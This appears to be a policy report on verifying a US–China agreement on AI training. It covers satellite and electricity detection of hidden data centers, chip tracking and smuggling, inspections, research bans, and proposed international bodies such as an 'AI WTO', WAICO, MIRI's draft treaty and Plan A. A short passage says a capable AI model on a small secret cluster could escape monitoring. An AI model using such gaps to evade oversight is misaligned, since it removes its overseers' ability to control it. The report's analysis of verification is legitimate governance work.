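*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellite images work well for finding data centers with about 10,000 H100-class chips or more, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, but that smaller sites are harder to detect. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a 2,000-square-meter building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

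The last column of this table assumes that the chips work at 40 percent of their peak speed:

| Chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Training compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10²³ |

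A site just small enough to escape satellite detection could pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. It would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ and eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites are therefore much better for enforcing a high limit than a low one, provided the cheater uses a single site and doesn't disguise it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if sites were deliberately concealed, nobody could rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days.

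Heat imaging and aerial photography also have limits. The newest commercial heat-imaging satellites can resolve details 3.5 meters across, enough to pick out a single hot roof, but factories have hot roofs too. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace.

Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays flat day and night, which can be a sign of a data center. Cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137, and some refrigerated warehouses have the same load pattern. The verifier would need the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the records. A load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

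Teague and colleagues examined whether a data center could be hidden on the seabed. A cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips would need 75 to 100 sealed pods and 150 to 200 megawatts. At a depth of 35 meters, even a modest current would spread the heat enough to keep the warming at the surface below natural variation. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the cluster, usually inside the country's territorial waters, and the transformers would sound like those of a wind farm.

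Building the underwater cluster would be harder to hide, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Someone would also have to repair the machines underwater. Teague and colleagues think a mine or an ordinary industrial building is a more likely choice.

Outsiders have had mixed success in finding data centers that nobody was trying to hide. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds large sites through news and satellite images, then estimates their size from permits, company disclosures and further images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had located sites housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An earlier dataset, in *Trends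 in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity. These figures are low partly because the researchers concentrated on large sites and public sources. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but they don't publish how much.

### Following chips and people

Tracing who owns the chips is easier than tracing where they are. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is around 5 percent of the total, and enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips.

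Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because they think it is too easy to build a secret data center or hide AI chips among other computers. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared site. Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Remote location checks could help afterward, but if a chip stops responding, it may be broken or stolen, and the checks can't show where it is.

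The chips already in use are a bigger problem, as smuggling shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. Trade figures also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

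Running 660,000 such chips together for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed could produce about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the 10²⁷ ceiling in the earlier example. A cluster that size would be hard to hide, and many of these chips probably sit in ordinary commercial data centers that China could declare. But a declaration would give American prosecutors evidence of smuggling, so owners would have a good reason to leave their chips off it. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a certain date.

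People can reveal what records and images miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. Rewards could be modeled on those of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

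The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone reports it. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 92 percent. With 50 people, it is 22 percent. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear for reasons like this.

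### From an anomaly to a challenge inspection

A suspicious image is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings and one of them hides a data center. A program that detects the real one but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will flag about 21 buildings, 20 of them wrongly. If electricity records or a separate intelligence source then rule out nine tenths of those 20, about three buildings remain, including the real data center.

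The verifier could first ask for an explanation. The owner of a refrigerated warehouse might resolve the suspicion with a few photographs. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the verifier could request a short-notice challenge inspection. A yearly quota of inspections, like those in the INF and New START treaties, would let it visit all three suspected sites without publicly accusing anyone or revealing which source had prompted the suspicion.

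Inspectors would want to watch the exits as soon as possible after giving notice. A cheater with 10,000 chips might be able to remove the servers, about 1,250 of them, overnight, but could hardly remove the transformers, cooling plant and network wiring too. Under managed access, the owner of an innocent factory could cover its production lines while inspectors checked the power supply and looked into every room large enough for server racks. If the owner refused to open one room, the inspectors might accept another test, such as cutting its power for an hour and watching whether the building's cooling load fell.

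This procedure would work much better for a site of 10,000 chips than for one of 100, which could be in almost any commercial building. To find the smaller site, a verifier would need a tip from someone who knew the address.

### Checking for banned research

Small sites matter because inventing better training methods takes far less compute than a frontier training run. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Better algorithms weaken a compute limit, so a long pause in AI development might also have to restrict research. Scher leaves open which research to ban and catalogs 28 ways to check or support compliance.

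Some verification methods depend on people. Researchers who can advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. An official from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent abuse. Full-time auditors could work inside AI companies, much as American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. Companies could also have several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that the company is doing no banned work. That would cost little, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent cheater. Lie detectors are also on the list, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

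Other methods depend on records. Research usually leaves behind notes, code and experiment logs, and an AI system could search these for new training methods and report only suspicious findings. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Software on work computers could track what researchers do, and companies could register their research plans in advance.

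The most promising check is to inspect the results of research rather than the researchers. A covert team could develop a new method on a few chips, but would probably need a large cluster to use it for a frontier model. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every large training run at declared sites might recognize a method that nobody had published or declared before the ban. This would not stop the research or catch training at a secret site, but it would keep the results out of the largest data centers.

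Verification is harder if AI systems do the research, because there may be no human team to interview and few people who could report a secret project. Inspectors could monitor AI models running on declared chips, but this monitoring, like interviews and whistleblowing, would miss a capable model on a small secret cluster.

These powers could also do serious harm. Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A warrant to search a scientist's computer for banned algorithms would also let officials read the scientist's messages. Requiring approval before publication would change a field in which researchers often share their code openly, and a vague ban could discourage work on medicine or AI safety that uses methods similar to the banned ones. An independent judge and automated searches that report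 only limited information would reduce the danger, but governments would still be closely watching tens of thousands of people. Counting chips is much less intrusive, so governments would have good reason to restrict research only if limits on compute were clearly failing.

### Whether access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. This is largely true for locating chips. They estimated in 2024 that secure location features built into chips were at least two years away, whereas inspectors with cameras could start immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites a finding that the most demanding form of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with destructive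 hardware tests and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

Access is a much weaker substitute for taps or reruns when inspectors need to learn what the chips are computing. They would need to see the code, the data and perhaps the weights, which managed access is supposed to keep hidden.

States tend to refuse broad access early. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even a supposedly trustless system requires each side to trust the inspectors and to believe that the other won't use inspections for spying. History supports this concern, since the United States rejected inspections of its biodefense work and China kept American inspectors away from audit files for more than a decade. But Soviet officials accepted American inspectors who stayed outside the factory at Votkinsk. States are more likely to accept narrow, well-defined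 visits than a general right to inspect.

Technology can narrow the scope of visits, but inspectors still need access to install it. The two governments could begin with visits to count chips, fit seals and connect meters at commercial sites, then add taps as engineers show that they work. Until then, switching chips off is the only physical check that gives a clear answer about what they are computing. At Rahman's prices, doing this at a site with 100,000 chips would leave about $5 billion of equipment idle.

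## An international body on the model of the IAEA, the OPCW or the WTO

Someone has to receive the inspectors' reports and decide what happens when they find a problem. The United States and China could do this themselves through a joint commission like the one under the INF Treaty, but many proposals would give the work to an international body. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which both send inspectors, and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO has no inspectors, but it is an attractive model because the largest economies mostly accepted its rulings for about 25 years, even when they lost.

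### What such a body would do

An AI body could set safety standards, inspect companies and data centers, judge disputes, and distribute benefits such as chips or access to models. No existing organization does all four well.

| Task | IAEA and OPCW | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Treaties fix the main duties, and members update the technical details slowly | Members negotiate trade rules by consensus and borrow many product standards from other bodies |
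| Inspecting | Their own inspectors visit declared sites | No inspectors; members report on themselves and complain about each other |
| Judging disputes | Member governments vote, and can refer a case to the UN Security Council | Independent panels rule, and the winner may retaliate |
| Distributing benefits | Technical help for members | Access to other members' markets |

Standards for AI would need frequent revision, which treaty organizations find difficult. The chemical weapons treaty lists the substances it controls most strictly, and its members left that list unchanged for 22 years. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, they took 20 months to agree to add the family of poisons used, and the change took effect about six months later. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, suggests a framework treaty to which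 members add protocols as they reach agreement. It also describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization gets nearly every country to adopt its standards by letting a country depart from one if it tells the others how. This works for runway markings, but a similar rule for AI would let a government announce that it would not test models for biological weapons risks and still comply.

The WTO often relies on standards written by other bodies. On food safety, for example, it refers members to a separate body of experts. An AI organization could likewise adopt tests written by AI safety institutes or by industry. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leading AI executives offered to work on international standards, and Brookings (2026) urged the G7 governments to accept the offer but make the standards enforceable.

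The WTO can manage without inspectors because most trade violations are hard to hide. Governments publish their tariffs, and an exporter who has to pay an illegal one soon complains. Hidden subsidies are harder to detect, and the WTO has been much less effective against them. A secret training run is more like a hidden subsidy than a tariff, because no foreign company faces a charge that would reveal it.

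The inspection agencies are weaker at judging and punishing violations. If the IAEA's board of 35 governments finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the country to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The council imposed sanctions that December. But the United States and China can each veto sanctions, so either could block any against itself. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, a mild penalty for a grave violation. The WTO's rules give no country a formal veto over a ruling. Once any appeal is over, the ruling takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. This worked until December 2019, when the appeals body stopped functioning, which let losing countries block rulings by appealing them.

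Benefits give countries a reason to join. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries that forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections can get help with nuclear power and medicine. Belfield proposes pairing an "IAEA for AI" with an "NPT for AI". The chemical weapons treaty also bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, which puts pressure on them to join. Huang proposes a technology fund paid for by advanced countries and a shared pool of compute. These would attract poorer countries, but the United States would probably supply much of the compute and get little in return.

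### Proposals for an inspection agency

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied inspection clauses in 33 treaties, propose a new AI organization with three layers. The first, a Global AI Monitoring Network, would do most of the monitoring by collecting data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any readings companies volunteered. In the second, inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member asked. In the third, certain anomalies in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another.

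The automatic trigger is a good way around a problem with the chemical weapons treaty, under which no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. But negotiators would have to choose how sensitive to make it. The satellite program in the earlier example raised about 20 false alarms for one real site, and each resulting inspection would cost money and might expose secrets. The monitoring network would also depend on data that governments control, and a government with a hidden data center would be unlikely to report its electricity use accurately.

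OpenAI supports a less demanding version. In May 2026, hours before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would back a global body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane compared this body with the IAEA. He said one way to create it could be to connect the US government's AI testing center with other countries' AI safety institutes.

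Such a network could agree on test methods, but it would lack the inspection power that makes the IAEA useful for verification, because a safety institute has no right to enter a foreign company's data center. OpenAI's leaders went further in May 2023, writing that the most powerful AI projects would probably need an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. Before Lehane spoke, White House officials had indicated that they would reject global governance of AI.

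Some European governments have gone further than the White House. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call, signed by leaders from more than 30 countries, for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also proposed exploring a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the institution as a possible UN-backed body.

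Komaitis supports the testing but doubts that a central institution is the answer. No single organization runs the internet; one body develops its technical standards, regional registries coordinate its addresses, and hundreds of teams respond to security incidents. Many of those teams formed after a self-copying program disrupted large parts of the network in 1988, and a forum founded in 1990 helps them share what they learn. Komaitis proposes building AI expertise in many countries and connecting it in a similar way. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also favored adapting many existing institutions over creating one body for everything.

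A network like this would spread testing skills well, and no single government could easily paralyze it. It is less suited to verification between rivals. Internet security teams share information because they face the same attackers, but an American team checking a Chinese company would need a right of entry, which membership in a forum doesn't give.

### How the WTO works

The WTO's system starts with *reciprocal concessions*. For example, the United States might promise to cap its tariff on machine tools at 4 percent in return for China's promise to cap its tariff on soybeans at 3 percent. Each country writes its limit into a schedule that covers thousands of products. Neither has to believe that free trade is good for its own sake, since each gets something for what it gives up.

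*Equal treatment* means that the trade terms a member gives one country must generally apply to all members. If China charges a 3 percent tariff on American soybeans, it generally can't charge more on Brazilian soybeans. Members also may not tax or regulate imports more harshly than similar goods made at home. There are exceptions, including for free trade areas.

WTO staff also carry out *policy reviews*. They write a report on each member's trade policies, the member's government writes its own, and the other members ask questions. The four largest traders are reviewed every three years and smaller ones less often. China had an additional review in each of its first eight years as a member, and another in its tenth. The reviews can embarrass a government but have no legal force.

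If one WTO member thinks another has broken the rules, the two must first try to settle it in talks. After 60 days the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts, to make a ruling. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing body of seven judges. A country that loses gets a reasonable time to change its policy. If it doesn't change it in time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising its own tariffs.

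Under *authorized retaliation*, a country that loses $500 million of exports a year to an illegal measure may block up to roughly $500 million of trade a year in return. It can't normally recover earlier losses. The largest award so far, in a dispute over European subsidies to Airbus, allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The award came in October 2019, fifteen years after the United States complained.

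### Building an "AI WTO"

People who propose a WTO for AI mean different things by it. The World Economic Forum (2025) published a proposal for "a digital World Trade Organization for algorithms", in which countries would share a basic protocol and add their own rules for fields such as health or defense. A small World Council for Cooperative Intelligence would harmonize and validate standards from existing bodies. This would help companies sell AI across borders, but it is much more like a standards office than a system for verifying limits on training.

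Bayer's (2025) *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* draws on both the IAEA and the WTO. The organization would aim to prevent disasters from autonomous AI and from the misuse of frontier systems, and Bayer wants the European Union to lead. But Kushe and Mugdha (2025) see free trade agreements as the best option while AI lacks a multilateral forum, and point out that negotiators designed the WTO mainly for trade in goods.

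For the United States and China, the most useful version would offer access to chips, AI models and markets in return for meeting safety rules. Its parts could correspond to the WTO's like this:

| WTO | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal concessions | Members sell each other chips and AI services if they test frontier models, report large training runs and protect model weights | The seller can't take back chips it has delivered |
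| Equal treatment | A model that meets the rules can enter any member's market | The United States would have to offer Chinese buyers the same terms as allies |
| Policy reviews | Staff examine each country's AI regulator, most often in the United States and China | A review can miss a secret program |
| Rulings | Neutral experts decide whether a country broke the rules | The evidence may be secret |
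| Authorized retaliation | The injured country suspends chip sales or market access | A cheater may already have gained a decisive lead |

Both countries have something to bargain with. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, and that China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals. It also describes how supply chains rerouted goods in response to American tariffs. An agreement would be more useful before either country finds substitutes for what the other offers, since a China that made enough advanced chips of its own would lose little if the United States stopped selling them.

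The threat of losing trade could help deter cheating. In the earlier deterrence example, if losing chips and markets raised the penalty for being caught from 5 to 20, the verifier would need only a 33 percent chance of catching a violation in time, instead of 67 percent.

Retaliation on WTO terms would help less than that. If it only matched the gain from cheating, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would still be 50 percent. A proportionate penalty is enough in trade because violations are usually public, but the penalty for a violation that is easy to hide has to be larger than the gain. The WTO also gives a country that loses a case time to stop the violation before retaliation begins. Under that rule, a country that finished a forbidden training run and then promised not to start another could keep the model and face no retaliation.

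An AI body would therefore need faster and heavier penalties than the WTO's. It could suspend access as soon as a country refused an inspection, without waiting for a final ruling. Renting out chips through data centers abroad would also help, because the owner can cut off a foreign customer at once, while exported chips keep working. The body would still need inspectors, or inspection reports from the two governments, to give its judges evidence to rule on.

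### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for enforcing AI rules through trade. The plan is modelled on aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which Wagman also draws on, rather than on the WTO. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries by checking whether their regulators met a minimum standard. Each country's regulator would license and monitor its own AI companies.

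Suppose a country loses its certificate because it lets its companies release dangerous models without testing them. Other members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country. A carmaker elsewhere could no longer sell members cars that use the country's driving software. Members could also stop exporting advanced chips to the country. A government would have to put these bans into its own law to keep its certificate, so any country that kept trading with the offender would risk the same bans. Trager and colleagues point out that countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas with sanctions they usually have to act together to enforce them.

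The arrangement protects company secrets better than an IAEA for AI would, because foreign inspectors would mostly deal with regulators. Countries without the expertise to monitor their own companies could ask the organization to do it for them. Trager and colleagues would start with a small group of countries if necessary and expand later.

Trade law has a close precedent for an AI import ban. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, and certified the countries that did. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the aim but ruled that the United States had treated some countries unfairly. It approved a revised version of the ban in 2001. An AI import ban might therefore survive a legal challenge if members applied the same standard to everyone and gave each country a fair chance to meet it, although judges might find it harder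 to trace AI in a supply chain than to establish which nets a trawler uses.

That tracing problem has grown since 2023. A company can use an AI model to write the software in a washing machine or to design its motor, and the finished product may show no sign of it. Freely downloadable models are even harder to track. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months and have more than 300,000 derivatives. Customs officers can't stop a download at the border or easily tell which products were made using a derivative. Controls on chip exports would be more practical, since chips are physical and few companies make them.

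The greater difficulty is that the plan might work on every country except the United States and China, the two that matter most. If the organization withdrew the American certificate, other members would have to ban goods that contain American AI, which few could afford to do. FATF's experience with Russia is discouraging. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Certificates could still be useful between the United States and China, even without a worldwide boycott, if each treated the other's loss of its certificate as a reason to suspend particular chip sales or inspections.

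Trager and colleagues also limit the plan to civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its military ran a secret project. They expect military arms control to be slower, and hope that civilian rules will provide a testing ground for it.

### The WTO's record with the United States and China

China joined the WTO in December 2001 after 15 years of negotiations. The United States has since filed more than 20 complaints against it and won most of those that reached a ruling. In March 2012, the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's limits on rare earth exports. The United States won the final appeal in August 2014, and China lifted its quotas in January 2015. The process was slow, but the ruling did lead China to change its policy.

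Other victories meant less in practice. A panel ruled in July 2012 that China was discriminating against foreign payment card companies. China changed the rules but did not license an American card network to process domestic payments until 2020. By then the larger American complaint was that China's subsidies and state-owned companies distorted trade in ways that WTO rules barely covered. In 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on the terms it did. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if China or the United States obeyed each rule but continued the activity the rules were supposed to restrain.

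The United States did most of the damage to the WTO's appeals body. It complained that the judges exceeded their powers and took too long, and it blocked new appointments as the judges' terms ran out. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal needs three. A country that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. When a panel found in September 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, the United States appealed and kept the tariffs. China had already retaliated without waiting for the WTO's permission.

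The national security exception may be an even bigger problem for AI. Trade rules let a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or an international emergency. The United States says that each country can decide when this applies. A WTO panel disagreed in a 2019 case about Russia. In 2022, other panels rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminum, including imports from allies. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings too, so they never took effect. When China complained about American controls on chip exports in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle national security questions. China has since cited its own security in restricting rare earths again.

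Governments occasionally used security as an excuse in WTO disputes over steel, but the US and China would invoke it constantly in disputes over AI, because both treat frontier models as a security matter. An AI agreement with the WTO's security exception would let either side ignore any rule whenever it wanted to.

Much of the WTO system still works. The WTO's director-general estimated in 2025 that about 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on its equal-treatment terms. China, the European Union and other members have set up a substitute for the appeals body, though the United States has not joined it. In July 2025 the substitute's arbitrators ruled against China in a patent case brought by the European Union. So China still accepts binding judgments in at least some disputes.

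WTO members have also found ways around the need for consensus. The countries behind a new agreement on electronic commerce asked twice in 2025 to add it to the WTO's rules but could not get every member to agree, according to their statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In 2026, Reuters reported, 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade decided to bring it into force among themselves. This is encouraging for a body with many members, but it doesn't help when the purpose of an agreement is to secure compliance from both the US and China and one of them refuses to join.

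An AI treaty could also avoid some of the WTO's mistakes. Negotiators could name replacement judges in advance, so that nobody could close the court by refusing to fill vacancies. They could leave out a general security exception and list the few military sites that inspectors may not enter. But a government can still add an exception in its own law. The chemical weapons treaty gives members no general right to refuse an inspection, yet a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security.

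### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest AI body does little of what these proposals call for. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, together with a 13-point plan for governing AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO is headquartered. Its stated aim is to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

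WAICO had 38 members by mid-August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Vietnam and Iran. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and all European Union members are absent. China is the only member on the list with a leading frontier AI developer, and the countries that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are not members.

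Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines WAICO's founding agreement article by article. WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and promoting cooperation in research. The agreement covers only civilian AI. The listed functions do not include inspection, and neither organ is a court.

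The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting are enough. Two thirds of the membership must attend, which is 26 of the 38 members. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes could carry a decision. No country has a veto, which would worry the United States if it ever considered joining a body with so many of China's partners. The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it, and Magliveras warns that an organization of three, where two members form a quorum, would defeat its own purpose. In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, Mchunu (2026) reported in November that China's legislature had ratified the agreement, citing a foreign ministry statement. The ministry described China as taking the lead and said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and helping developing countries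 build AI capacity.

Of the four tasks, WAICO is therefore best suited to distributing benefits, with some influence over standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes it as part of China's effort to shape global rules with the support of developing countries, and reports that China has outlined about 5,000 training opportunities through regional forums. One contributor to a discussion by CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies, suggests that it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO mainly as a rule-making body. The functions in the agreement support that view, at least for now. Huang's stronger version, with binding safety standards and a facility for evaluating frontier models, is still a proposal.

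The United States leads its own groups, including Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains that had 25 signatories by August. The Next Web reports that the State Department had also drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that signed a separate American statement on AI against joining "duplicative initiatives". The letter did not mention WAICO, and the department had not sent it. The two governments can still sign the same document when it commits them to little. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies on 2 September. The statement supported innovation and workforce development.

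### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations is the one forum on AI that includes both countries and nearly everyone else. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and an annual dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. The first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew on the panel's first report (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good.

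The panel's experts could help an agreement between the two countries by explaining, for example, how fast better algorithms are weakening a compute limit. Neither government would then have to rely on the other's scientists. But Magliveras notes that neither UN body can make binding rules and that governments are not discussing a treaty that would create them. Guterres, who has pressed for human control of AI, is also stepping down after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical to the UN's role.

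None of these bodies can inspect a data center, demand a training log or test a model without the developer's consent. To do so, the UN panel and dialogue would need a new mandate from governments, and probably a treaty. WAICO's Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up an inspection office if enough members agreed, but the office would have no right to enter a data center in the United States.

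## Complete plans for a verified US–China agreement

Two plans describe agreements that would let foreign inspectors into American and Chinese data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a year-by-year scenario from July 2026. Both assume that companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. MIRI's treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040.

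### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low enough to ban the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

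Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored facility. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limits would be much easier to break in secret, because the same cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²³ in six months.

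The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make this calculation out of date. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, the slowest rate of progress given earlier, then in three years 16 H100s could take 67 days to reach a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Under the draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, which would help inspectors spot banned research. A related draft, *Article IX*, would station auditors in some organizations that used to do AI research.

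The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and at first they would be its only members. Both would have to consent to any new decision, and each could veto decisions by the technical body under it. The council would approve challenge inspections, so these rules appear to let either government block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own efforts to gather information about the other.

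The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. It therefore treats any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so verifiers would not have to prove what a violator intended. The response would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means. That threat is believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean a confrontation between nuclear powers.

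### Plan A

In the scenario hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, a US president proposes the deal in the late 2020s, after a series of alarming advances in AI. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs while negotiators work out lasting rules. Training then resumes under monitoring.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the two countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, but the countries could extend the pause indefinitely if they hadn't solved alignment by then.

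Inspectors would track new and existing chips, much as Scher and Thiergart propose, and confirm that owners had moved them to licensed data centers. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Monitoring would use network taps and reruns like those that engineers are now testing, and the equipment would take another one or two years to develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

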